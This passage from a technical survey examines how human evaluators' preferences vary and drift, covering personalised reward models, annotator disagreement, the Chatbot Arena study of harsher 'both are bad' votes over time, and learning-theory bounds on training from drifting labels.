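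Adding a personal deviation for each user to a model's shared weights did not measurably improve its predictions. The test used 200 users from Community Alignment, a multi-country preference dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. The model was about 67% accurate, and removing the personal deviations changed this by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. There was no gain even for users with at least 250 comparisons, or on PRISM, where users had far fewer. For 60 new users, learning a deviation from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone.

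The method can find strong personal preferences. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But real differences could be weaker, or depend on things that the existing reward model's features don't capture, so the researchers claim only that their method found no useful personal preferences, not that users have none.

They also report that the longer answer won about half the time, and conclude that length doesn't predict preference. That doesn't follow from the pooled figure, because a mix of people who prefer short answers and people who prefer long ones could produce the same figure. The failure of the personal weights is better evidence against a strong split, if the features include length.

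An earlier result that suggested much larger gains came from a formatting error. The released code for LoRe, a personalised method that Bose and colleagues published in 2025, gave accuracies of about 98%. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code formatted rejected answers with brackets and quotation marks but left chosen answers as plain text, so a model could identify the chosen answer from its punctuation. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%. Applying the retest formula could have raised suspicion earlier, because a ceiling of 98% requires people to repeat at least 96% of their choices.

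*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also estimates how much knowing about a user might improve predictions. The best reward model predicted 75.9% of the labels, while a language model given the criteria for each user's preferred answer predicted 97.8% to 99.1%, depending on the subject. The paper attributes the gap to reward models' failure to infer what users want, and rules out noise in the data. If the labels follow directly from the criteria, though, the high scores show that a model can apply written criteria, not that users would choose so consistently themselves.

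### Is disagreement signal or noise?

Many researchers who work with language data argue that disagreement between annotators is information and should stay in the dataset. Leonardelli and colleagues trace this view to 2005 and include a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank among its supporting works. One argument is that majority voting can create noise. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe two posts that contain the same phrase but go to different panels. Most annotators on one panel find the phrase offensive, but most on the other don't. The majority labels then contradict each other, even if every annotator is consistent.

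Supporters of modelling individual annotators don't always expect it to improve accuracy. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) defends the approach because it preserves minority opinions, even though the paper's model of individual annotators failed to beat an ordinary one on the competition's measures.

Other researchers emphasise carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges some items carefully and answers the rest at random, for example because they are tired. They write that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets. But they also point out that preference comparisons usually have no true label, so it is hard to tell how much of this noise comes from carelessness.

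Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. Disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is a mistake to correct, but disagreement about whether a text is sexist can reflect annotators' experiences and beliefs, and developers should keep it. They also warn against using strict rules to force agreement, citing a study of television violence whose coders agreed well but whose rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

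The pool that splits over length shows why developers need retests to tell evaluators with different preferences from careless ones. Suppose a company checks its evaluators against an expert who always prefers long answers. Careful evaluators who prefer short answers would agree with the expert 5% of the time, and someone who tossed a coin would agree 50% of the time, so the company would dismiss the careful evaluators first. In a retest, the careful evaluators would repeat 90.5% of their choices and the coin-tosser 50%. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking annotators against their own earlier answers for this reason.

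Retests can show which disagreement is predictable, but the developer still has to decide which of it the model should reproduce. Some products don't require a choice between evaluators. A chatbot, for example, can give short answers to users who like them and long answers to everyone else. But a filter for toxic comments makes one decision for the whole community, so someone must choose whose judgements count. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online moderators to make this choice by selecting the make-up of a 12-person jury, whose verdicts a model then predicted. The share of non-White members in the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool, and these juries changed the decision on 14% of comments.

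## Do evaluators' standards change over time?

Evaluators' standards seem to change over time, at least when they judge whether an answer is good enough. Their choices between two answers look steadier. When standards drift, most of the verdicts that change move in the same direction, unlike the random inconsistency in retests.

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and picks the better one, declares a tie or clicks "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the site's public log to test whether voters became harsher towards models that hadn't changed.

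### The same models, month after month

Some model names on the site refer to products that their makers keep updating. Chen and colleagues kept only fixed versions, which were either dated snapshots such as gpt-4-0613 or models with publicly downloadable parameters. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters called both answers bad 17.1% of the time.

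A simple monthly average would mix changes in the voters with changes in which models the site was showing. The researchers therefore fitted

$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{months} + \text{error}$$

where α_p is a separate constant for each pair of models p. The constants absorb how good each pair is, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models change. It came to 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Using only the votes from 2024, when the site was busiest, it was 1.91.

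Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for every pair, and the overall share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The site's overall figures don't show this, because better models kept replacing older ones. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

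### A bar that both answers can miss

Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a threshold. A voter sees two answers of quality q_a and q_b and accepts an answer only if its quality is at least r. The voter clicks "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

and otherwise chooses the better answer. Suppose the answers are worth 5 and 6 out of 10 to a particular voter. With a threshold of 5.5 she votes for the second answer, and with a threshold of 7 she rejects both. She likes the second answer more in either case, so her ranking of the two hasn't changed.

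The votes are consistent with this. As "both are bad" votes became more common, the share of votes for one of the two answers fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. When voters did choose an answer, and the two models' ratings differed by at least a small margin, they chose the higher-rated model's answer 66.7% of the time. In 2024 that share changed by an estimated 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change over the 7.4 months. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months.

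The ranking was less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level within a few months, and from December onwards it stayed 4.1 to 6.0 points below. Those months had few votes on a small set of models, so this may not mean much, but the claim that comparisons hold steady depends on the 2024 data. The threshold model doesn't guarantee steady comparisons either. A higher threshold removes some comparisons from the decisive votes, and the stronger model's share stays the same only if it was winning those about as often as the rest.

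A voter can also become harsher without changing their threshold, by reading more closely and noticing more flaws, which lowers q_a and q_b. The votes don't show whether the voter's threshold changed or the voter read more closely, and Chen and colleagues count both as a rise in standards.

Drift in voters' standards can make their votes harder to predict even when it doesn't change the best guess. If voters reject a pair 15.5% of the time at first and 23.3% later, the best guess is still that the next voter won't reject it, but that guess is now wrong about 50% more often.

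### Other things that could have changed

If voters asked harder questions over time, the same models would give worse answers. The log doesn't contain the prompts, but it records their language, whether they involve code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned. Controlling for these lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single question and answer, the trend is 1.30 points a month.

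A company can also serve a fixed model with different hidden instructions or a shorter limit on its answers. The trend was 1.41 among pairs of dated snapshots from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 1.16 among pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length. The site's developers also edited the voting page 56 times. Comparing only votes cast between the same two edits gave a trend of 1.03. The trend was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis that Chen and colleagues report, and statistically significant in 27.

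The exception is the version that uses only prompts many people submitted, which is the closest to a test on fixed items. Its estimate of 1.61 has a large standard error, 0.96, because it has few votes.

The recorded features of the prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair of models, so features that the log doesn't record could explain much more. For example, a fixed model's training data doesn't cover events after a certain date. Someone who asked such a model in 2024 about that year's news would have received an outdated answer, like the reply that Jacob Zuma is South Africa's president. Both models' answers to such questions would get worse with time even though neither model changed. None of the controls accounts for this effect, and its size is unknown.

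Some of the rise also came in jumps. The share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and by 8.7 points on 7 August, when daily traffic grew from about 5,800 comparisons to 7,500. A standard that rises with experience shouldn't move that far in a few days, so new visitors, or people trying unusual prompts on a new model, seem more likely causes. However, the trend is still 1.56 without the final week, which includes the August jump.

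### Were they the same people?

Among 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, Chen and colleagues found a rise of 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. This suggests that the change didn't come only from harsher people replacing more lenient ones. Among identifiers that judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30, although this estimate uses only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

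Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. With each month, people casting their first recorded vote were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI model against all the AI they have used, including products they tried elsewhere. This standard appears to change slowly, since seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next.

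The weak point is the identifier, which comes from the voter's network address. One address can cover a family, an office or a university, and one person can use several. If the people behind an address change, part of the rise within the same voter reflects a change in who votes. A single person may also ask harder questions with practice, which could produce a rise even if their standards stay the same. Votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than other votes in the same month.

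Verdicts on unchanged models became harsher, and a hidden change in prompts would have to be large to explain all of the rise. It is less certain how much of the rise comes from individuals raising their standards, because nobody judged the same saved answers twice. The study is a preprint. Its voters chose to spend their time comparing chatbots and its data end in August 2024, so its monthly rate may not apply to paid evaluators or to the models of 2026.

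### Correcting for drift with fixed references

A platform can estimate drift from models that it knows are unchanged and subtract it from its other results. For example, suppose voters reject a company's assistant in 15% of comparisons in January and 22% in June. If the rejection rate for pairs of unchanged models rose by 6 points over the same months, subtracting that drift leaves a 1-point rise that could be due to the assistant getting worse.

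Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. Before the correction, the "both are bad" share rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18 models. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. The share still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

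The correction works whatever the cause of the drift, as long as the drift affects all the models equally, so its success isn't evidence of rising standards. If everyone had started asking harder questions, the correction using the reference pairs would have removed that effect too.

The assumption that the shift is equal can also fail. In the threshold model, raising the threshold has the most effect on judgements of answers close to it and hardly any on judgements of answers far above it. On Chatbot Arena the trend was similar for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of pairs (1.63, 1.76 and 1.75), but it ranged from 1.52 for Japanese prompts to 3.75 for Korean ones. Subtracting the overall trend of 1.71 would leave more than half of the drift in votes on Korean prompts.

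Chen and colleagues point out that saved prompts with saved answers would be a stricter reference than fixed models, because fixed models still receive new prompts. They also advise platforms to publish the uncorrected figure. If people now need more from an AI model than they did in 2023, the harsher, uncorrected figure better describes their satisfaction.

### Changes within a session

Evaluators can also change within an hour, though the cause is often attention more than standards. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) re-examined CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for small pictures, in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. The 2,571 annotators each labelled 200 pictures in a row, and their average accuracy was 94.9%. For 18 of them (0.7%), accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first hundred pictures and the second.

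One of the 18 annotators labelled about 120 pictures almost perfectly, and then their accuracy collapsed. Another's accuracy dropped to about 15% around the middle of the session and then recovered. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, while several others were close to guessing for most of the session. Other annotators labelled the same pictures accurately, so the pictures didn't cause the errors.

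These drops are better described as runs of mistakes than as changes in standards, because someone who starts calling cats trucks hasn't adopted a new definition of "cat". Chance probably accounts for a few of them. An annotator with a constant accuracy of 80% would score more than 10 points lower on the second of two sets of 100 pictures about 3% of the time. Counting the annotators who gained more than 10 points would show how many of the drops are due to chance.

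Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. This could be a change of standard if the radiologists became more cautious, but they may just have been tired. Either could lead them to flag more healthy patients, but greater caution would also lead them to catch more cancers. Specificity doesn't measure how many cancers they caught, so we can't tell from it which happened.

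Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist whose accuracy varies, using the daily pattern in a study of 117,402 reports. They had to exaggerate the variation because realistic variation was too small to affect which cases their system should hand to the radiologist.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) argues that evaluators' standards can shift within minutes. It uses data from 50 people who watched a program learn to play simple games and scored its behaviour as it played, for five to ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect progress. They show plots in which the same person gave very different scores to similar behaviour. But the plots don't show when the person gave each score, so random inconsistency would look the same. If Ji and Chen are right, people should give similar behaviour lower scores later in the session, which could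 be checked with the same data.

### Hidden repeats

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) checked for drift in their study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase, mainly as annoying or legitimate, without knowing the year each came from. In each of two batches, 40 items that an annotator had seen early on reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items (76%), and the other to 67 (84%).

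Few of the changed labels involved "annoying", so the repeats show little sign of growing irritation within a batch. Labels changed more between batches. The second annotator found more uses annoying in the second batch than in the first. The first annotator's rate for 2026 papers was about 11.5% in both batches, but it rose to 17.9% in a third set that the two labelled later. The second annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0% in that set.

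If we treat the items as independent, the first annotator's rise is a little over two standard errors, and the second annotator's fall is about one and a half. The rise may well be real, as the first annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, but the fall could easily be chance. Neither change measures a shift in standards alone, because the third set also contained different items, many of them from papers written by language models.

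Zamaraeva and colleagues protected their main result, the comparison between years, by mixing uses from different years in random order. An annotator who grows more irritated while labelling will then find more uses annoying from both 2019 and 2026, which distorts the comparison less than it distorts either year's rate.

### Categories that widen as cases become rare

The researchers also kept some 2019 uses in the second batch because how common a category is can affect how readily people apply it. The best-known demonstration is *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), by Levari and colleagues, in which people saw a long series of dots ranging from very blue to very purple and judged whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when Levari and colleagues warned them about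 it or paid them to be consistent. The same pattern appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

Evaluators who check a model's answers for harm could be affected in the same way. As training makes the model safer, they see fewer clearly harmful answers and may start to label milder ones as harmful. The developer would then see the share of answers labelled harmful level off while the model was still improving.

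A follow-up study, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu et al., 2021), reproduced the effect and found that feedback reversed it. When people learned after each dot whether they were right, they became less willing to call a dot blue as blue dots became rare. Giving evaluators constant feedback may therefore stop the category from widening but make them miss more cases.

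### Criteria that form during grading

People may also change their criteria because they are still working out what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add new criteria and reinterpret old ones, which the researchers call criteria drift.

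Suppose Lena is grading summaries of novels for accuracy. The fifth summary is accurate but gives away the ending, so she decides that spoilers are a fault. She didn't consider spoilers when she labelled the first four. Unlike the people who judged the dots, Lena has good reasons for her new standard, and her later labels are a better guide to what she wants, so she should relabel the first four summaries. With only nine participants, the study can show that evaluators change their standards in this way, but not how often.

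Detailed rules and training don't prevent drift altogether. For *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2000), Congdon and McQueen followed 16 trained raters who marked the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days. At the end, the raters marked the first day's work again. Ten of the 16 were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Testing organisations often deal with this by mixing essays that already have an agreed score into each rater's pile and retraining raters whose marks differ too much from the agreed scores.

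### Does stress change what evaluators prefer?

Working conditions could shift many evaluators' standards at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that evaluators under prolonged stress, for instance from reading distressing material, come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and delay advice.

If a fraction f of the labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability of that answer rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting answer. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this shift.

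It could also be hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200, and verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The effective number of independent evaluators is then

$$\frac{1000}{1 + 199 \times 0.1} \approx 48$$

The correlation doesn't make the average shift any larger, but it makes estimates of the shift much less precise.

These values are all illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from evaluators. The evidence they cite about strain comes mostly from content moderators, who remove harmful posts, and they acknowledge there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Only one of their five predictions would be tested directly on evaluators, namely that their preference for comforting answers grows as they see more distressing material. Testing it requires records that companies keep private.

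A planned pilot study would measure the emotional style of answers from three training stages of an open model, Tülu 3 8B. But GPT-4o supplied the preference labels for that model's newly generated comparisons, so the pilot can't show how stress affects people. The researchers describe it as a test of their measuring instrument. A direct test would randomly assign some evaluators to more distressing material than others and compare how both groups judge the same neutral items before and after exposure. Such a test would need ethical review.

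### Telling new standards from new people and new items

A rise in the rejection rate can come from stricter evaluators, different evaluators or worse answers. A company can separate them if it saves old answers and has people judge them again. Suppose its January team rejected 20% of January's answers, and its June team rejects 30% of June's. Nobody has left, but new evaluators have joined. In June, the company mixes some of January's answers into everyone's normal work without saying so:

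| Evaluators | Answers | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| January team, in January | January's | 20% |
| January team, in June | January's | 24% |
| Whole June team | January's | 27% |
| Whole June team | June's | 30% |

Each row changes one thing. The original evaluators have become 4 points stricter, the newcomers add 3 points, and the new answers add another 3. Without the two middle rows, the company would know only that the total had risen by 10 points.

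The closest comparison in the Chatbot Arena study uses the same identifier and the same pair of models but new prompts and answers, so it can't fully separate the first of these effects from the last. The essay study separates them better because the same raters marked the same work twice.

The company should choose the repeated answers at random. If it repeated only rejected answers, some of those rejections would have been mistakes that evaluators didn't make again, so they would look more lenient the second time even if their standards hadn't changed. The repeated answers should make up only a small part of the work, because a different mix of good and bad answers could itself change evaluators' standards. Enough time should pass for evaluators to forget their first judgements.

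Detecting a small shift in standards requires many repeated judgements. Suppose the original evaluators judge 500 answers a second time and change their verdict on 20% of them, from acceptance to rejection on 12% and from rejection to acceptance on 8%. The rejection rate rises by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points, so the rise is barely distinguishable from ordinary inconsistency. With 2,000 answers, the standard error would be 1 point.

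## How well can a model follow a standard that keeps changing?

A model learns from evaluators' past verdicts, so it lags behind a changing standard. A million labels from last January would show very precisely what evaluators thought then, but not what has changed since. When the standard keeps changing, adding more old labels therefore stops bringing a model closer to the error floor.

*New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) gives a bound on a model's error on the next item. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of labels grows. Another part, the average difference between the past distributions and the next one, tends to grow as the developer adds older labels. Mohri and Muñoz Medina point out that nobody should expect such a bound to fall to zero.

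### How far back to look

The drift rate, Δ (delta), is the share of items whose correct label changes from one step to the next, where each step brings one new label. If Δ is 0.0001, up to 10% of items have a different correct label after 1,000 steps.

The VC dimension, written d here, is the largest number of items that the available rules can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible those rules are. Rules that accept every answer above some quality threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can accept an answer of quality 5 and reject one of quality 6. Rules that weight ten features and accept an answer if the weighted total is above zero have a VC dimension of 10.

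Suppose the developer trains only on the last m labels, called the window. A short window contains too few labels to learn from, and a long one contains outdated labels. The oldest label in the window is m steps old, so at most a share mΔ of the items has changed since then. Without label noise, learning from m labels leaves an error of about d/m, so the total is roughly

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{d}{m} + m\Delta$$

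The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at m = √(d/Δ). Each term is then √(dΔ). With d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is about 316 labels and each term is about 3%.

If the labels are noisy, and nothing is known about the noise, the learning term falls more slowly:

$$\text{excess error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + m\Delta$$

The terms are now equal at m = (d/Δ²)^(1/3), which gives an excess error of about (dΔ)^(1/3). In the same example, the window grows to 1,000 labels and the excess error rises to about 10%. Using the last 4,000 labels would halve the learning term to 5% but raise the drift term to 40%.

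These formulas ignore constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing cases but not for forecasting a particular model's error. Here are the results for other drift rates, still with d = 10:

| Drift rate Δ | Window, no noise | Error, no noise | Window, noisy labels | Excess error, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 3,162 | 0.3% | 21,544 | 2.2% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 4,642 | 4.6% |
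| 0.0001 | 316 | 3.2% | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10.0% | 215 | 21.5% |

Noise and drift are harder to handle together than separately. Averaging out noise takes more labels, so the developer has to include older ones, which may reflect an earlier standard.

Collecting labels faster helps, because Δ measures how much the evaluators' standards change per label. If the company collects twice as many labels a month while the standards change at the same speed, Δ halves. Halving the error takes four times as many labels a month if the labels are noiseless, and eight times as many if they are noisy.

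### What no method can beat

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, studied noise-free labels. Their method picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recent labels. They also proved that, for weighted-sum rules like the one with ten features, no algorithm can keep its error much below √(dΔ), where Δ is the drift rate, even with unlimited computing power.

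For example, suppose there are ten equally common kinds of item, and the standard for each kind may or may not have started to change 316 labels ago. The share of changed items grows from zero to about 3% over that period, so only about five of the 316 labels fall on changed items. For most of the ten kinds, the developer has no label that would reveal a change. Earlier labels wouldn't help, because they all come from before the change.

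The constants in such guarantees can be large. According to Hanneke and colleagues' summary, Helmbold and Long's guarantee of an error ε requires past rules in the window to differ from the current one on an average of no more than ε/24 of items. For a guaranteed error of 10%, the average difference can be no more than about 0.4% of items.

*The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1999) removed a logarithmic factor from the noise-free result, so the achievable rate matches the lower bound. It also allowed the mix of items to change gradually, and showed that an excess error of about (dΔ)^(1/3) is achievable when labels are noisy.

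Barve and Long (1997), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved that the cube root can't be improved in general. A learner facing arbitrary noise can stay within ε of the best available rule only if the drift rate Δ is no higher than about ε³/d. For noisy labels, Δ is the total variation distance between successive distributions, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of labelled items. If there is no noise and the mix of items stays the same, Δ equals the share of items that change label.

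Total variation distance can overstate how much a change affects prediction. If users start asking about travel instead of cooking, the distance may be large even though every available rule is as accurate as before. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore use the discrepancy, the largest change in the expected loss of any available rule. The cube-root bound then gives a useful guarantee in some cases where the total variation distance would be too large for one.

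A company can estimate one version of the discrepancy from unlabelled items, which are cheap to collect, but this version measures only changes in the items. If evaluators become stricter while the prompts stay the same, it remains at zero, so the company needs new labels to detect the stricter standard.

### Random slips and worst-case noise

The cube root applies to noise of any pattern, including verdicts that follow a rule the model can't represent. Random slips do less damage. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, studied labels that flip independently with a probability of at most ρ, where ρ is below one half. This is the Massart condition with a lead of at least 1 − 2ρ on every item. They showed that the best achievable excess error is then about

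$$\sqrt{\frac{d\Delta}{1-2\rho}}$$

With flip rates of up to 30% and the same d and Δ as before, the excess error is about 5% with a window of 500 labels. Preference data probably fall between this case and the worst case, because evaluators split almost evenly on some comparisons. Balancing the earlier Tsybakov rate for α = 1 against drift in the same way suggests an excess error of (dΔ)^(2/5), or about 6%.

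However, the method that achieves the square root has to find the rule with the fewest disagreements, which can take an impractical amount of computing. Ma and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for weighted-sum rules, provided no item lies too close to the rule's boundary, but its error again grows with Δ^(1/3). If flip rates vary between items, its guarantee is also weaker because it starts from the highest possible flip rate instead of the error floor.

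There is evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better than the cube root, even if every label has the same one-in-three chance of flipping. The evidence covers a broad family of algorithms and relies on an unproven conjecture, so a better fast algorithm may still exist. For now, a developer with ordinary computing resources should probably expect the cube root even when the noise is mild.

### When nobody knows the drift rate

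These formulas give the best window only if Δ is known, and a developer rarely knows it. Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that doesn't need Δ when the labels are noise-free. In the example with ten kinds of item, the best window contained about five labels that an unchanged rule would get wrong, and in general that number is roughly proportional to d. Their algorithm therefore extends the window backwards for as long as a single rule can fit all but about d (ignoring logarithmic factors) of the labels. It works even if the drift speeds up, slows down or includes occasional sudden jumps.

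Random labelling errors would make the algorithm stop when the standard hadn't changed. If evaluators mislabel 20% of items, even the correct rule disagrees with about ten labels in a window of 50, so with d = 10 the algorithm would stop at around that point.

Mazzetto and Upfal's *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* solves the problem for noisy labels. The algorithm starts with the newest label and keeps doubling its window of recent labels. Before going from 1,000 labels to 2,000, for example, it compares every available rule's error rate on the newest 1,000 with its rate on the newest 2,000. If the largest difference is small enough to be due to chance, the window grows. Otherwise the algorithm stops and trains on the newest 1,000.

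To find the largest difference without checking the rules one by one, the developer reverses the newer 1,000 labels, leaves the older 1,000 as they are, and trains a model on both. If the standard hasn't changed, a rule that fits the older labels gets the reversed ones wrong, so no rule can do much better than chance. If evaluators now reject what they used to accept, the older labels and the reversed newer ones agree on those items, and a rule can fit both.

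Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the error bound for the best window. If there is no drift, the algorithm uses nearly all the data, or at least half of it. It can also use a long window when the standard moves back and forth within a narrow range, for example if evaluators are stricter every morning and more lenient every afternoon. A method based on a fixed Δ would count each swing as further movement away from the present standard and discard labels that are still useful.

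The constant factor is large, though, and the algorithm needs the best-fitting rule, which training a neural network only approximates. A simpler option is to train a model on each of several windows and compare the models on the newest labels, although a company may have too few new labels to tell which of two similar windows works better.

### A year of absolute verdicts

Suppose a company has collected verdicts of "acceptable" or "not acceptable" at an even rate for twelve months. Its evaluators have become harsher by 1.71 percentage points a month, as fast as the Chatbot Arena voters in Chen and colleagues' study. The labels are six months old on average, so they understate the current rejection rate by about 10 points. If the company trains a model on these labels and uses it for six months without retraining, the gap grows to about 20 points.

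The company may not notice this from the model's accuracy. Suppose the probability of rejection was spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, and has since risen by 10 points on each. The best guess changes only for items that moved from just below one half to just above it. Evaluators are still almost evenly divided on those items, so the old guesses add only about 1 point of error. The model's predicted rejection rate, however, is 10 points too low.

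The window formulas give a rough idea of how much history to use. At 10,000 labels a month, a shift of 1.71 points a month makes Δ about 0.0000017. With d = 10 and worst-case noise, the best window is about 15,000 labels, or six weeks, and the excess error is about 2.6%. At 1,000 labels a month, the best window is only about 3,200 labels but reaches back further, to just over three months, and the excess error rises to about 5.5%.

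A reward model is much more flexible than a rule with ten weights. Raising d to 10,000 would make the windows ten times as long and the excess errors ten times as high. Bounds that large are of little use, and they are probably too pessimistic for a reward model built on a language model that already encodes a lot of information about the answers it scores. The company would do better to choose its window by testing.

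### Giving older labels less weight

A window gives a label full weight until it reaches a certain age, then discards it. Weighting by age reduces a label's influence gradually instead. *ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026), a method for weighting training data by quality, multiplies each contribution's weight by e^(−δt), where t is its age in years and δ is a decay rate. The suggested rates range from 0.001 for mathematics, which halves a contribution's weight about every 700 years, to 0.5 or more for news, which halves it every 1.4 years or less.

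Neither rate would suit the company's verdicts. With a long history and a steady flow of labels, the average age of the weighted data is 1/δ, which is two years at the rate for news. If evaluators became harsher by 1.71 points a month for that long, the model would be about 41 points behind. Halving a label's weight every three months would cut the average age to 4.3 months and the gap to about 7 points.

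Weighting labels by age has little advantage over using a fixed window when drift is steady. In a simple average, exponential weights with an average age of six months give the same random variation and the same lag as a twelve-month window. Exponential weighting mainly avoids sudden changes in the model when a large batch of labels leaves the window.

Another option is to estimate the trend and extrapolate it, for instance by giving the model each label's date as an input. Mohri and Muñoz Medina mention that Freund and Mansour obtained better guarantees for drift at a constant rate. But extrapolation makes predictions worse if the trend stops or reverses. Subtracting the drift measured on fixed references doesn't require predicting future drift, but it assumes that the drift affects all items equally.

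### Keeping what hasn't changed

Comparisons between answers can stay useful for longer than absolute verdicts, because an evaluator who raises their threshold accepts fewer answers but may still rank them in the same order. The 2024 Chatbot Arena votes fit this pattern.

A company can learn the order of answers from old comparisons and the threshold from recent verdicts. The threshold has a VC dimension of 1. With Δ = 0.0001 and worst-case noise, relearning the threshold takes a window of about 460 labels and leaves an excess error of about 4.6%, compared with 1,000 labels and 10% for relearning all ten weights.

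This works only if the drift is in the threshold. After the guidelines change in the February example, the old comparisons rank the wrong answer higher, and a new threshold can't correct that. Comparisons also can't show whether either answer is good enough, so the company still needs some absolute verdicts.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) introduces NS-DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) for preferences that drift over time. DPO trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and it weights all comparisons equally. NS-DPO gives older comparisons exponentially less weight. In a simulation with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps, it learned the current preferences better than DPO did. The researchers also tested it with the language model Llama 2, under several types and strengths of drift.

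The simulation compared NS-DPO with versions of DPO that used only the last 33 or 50 steps. Preferences stayed the same from step 67 to step 100, so a 33-step window contained practically no outdated comparisons. Someone working with real evaluators wouldn't know when the last change had ended, and would have to choose the window or the discount from the data.

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) tracks individual users. Its system summarises product reviews and estimates how much weight a user gives to aspects such as durability or value for money. Each time the user rates a summary, the system slightly adjusts its estimate. The paper measures drift by adding up all the changes in a user's true weights, so the same amount of drift could come from one large change of mind or many small ones.

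The system also compares each rating with a baseline calculated from the same user's past ratings. If someone gradually becomes harsher about every summary, the baseline falls too, so the system doesn't treat the lower ratings as a loss of interest in particular aspects. Comparisons cancel a moving threshold in the same way, and both methods rely on the change affecting all ratings similarly.

Roy and colleagues used simulated feedback to test how well the system adapts to users. In a separate study, people preferred summaries written for a described scenario to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. This suggests tailoring is useful, but it isn't evidence that the system can keep up with a real person's changing interests.

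All these methods assume that the latest standard is the right target. Mou and colleagues instead assume, in their system for radiologists, that the correct diagnosis stays fixed. The system uses a record of the radiologist's recent successes and mistakes to decide whether to give her the next case. If her accuracy drops late in the morning, the system relies more on its own classifier. Retraining the model on her late-morning verdicts would teach it the mistakes she makes when tired. The system only works if someone later verifies at least some of her decisions, which is possible for a diagnosis but rarely for a matter of taste.

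### When the model changes its evaluators

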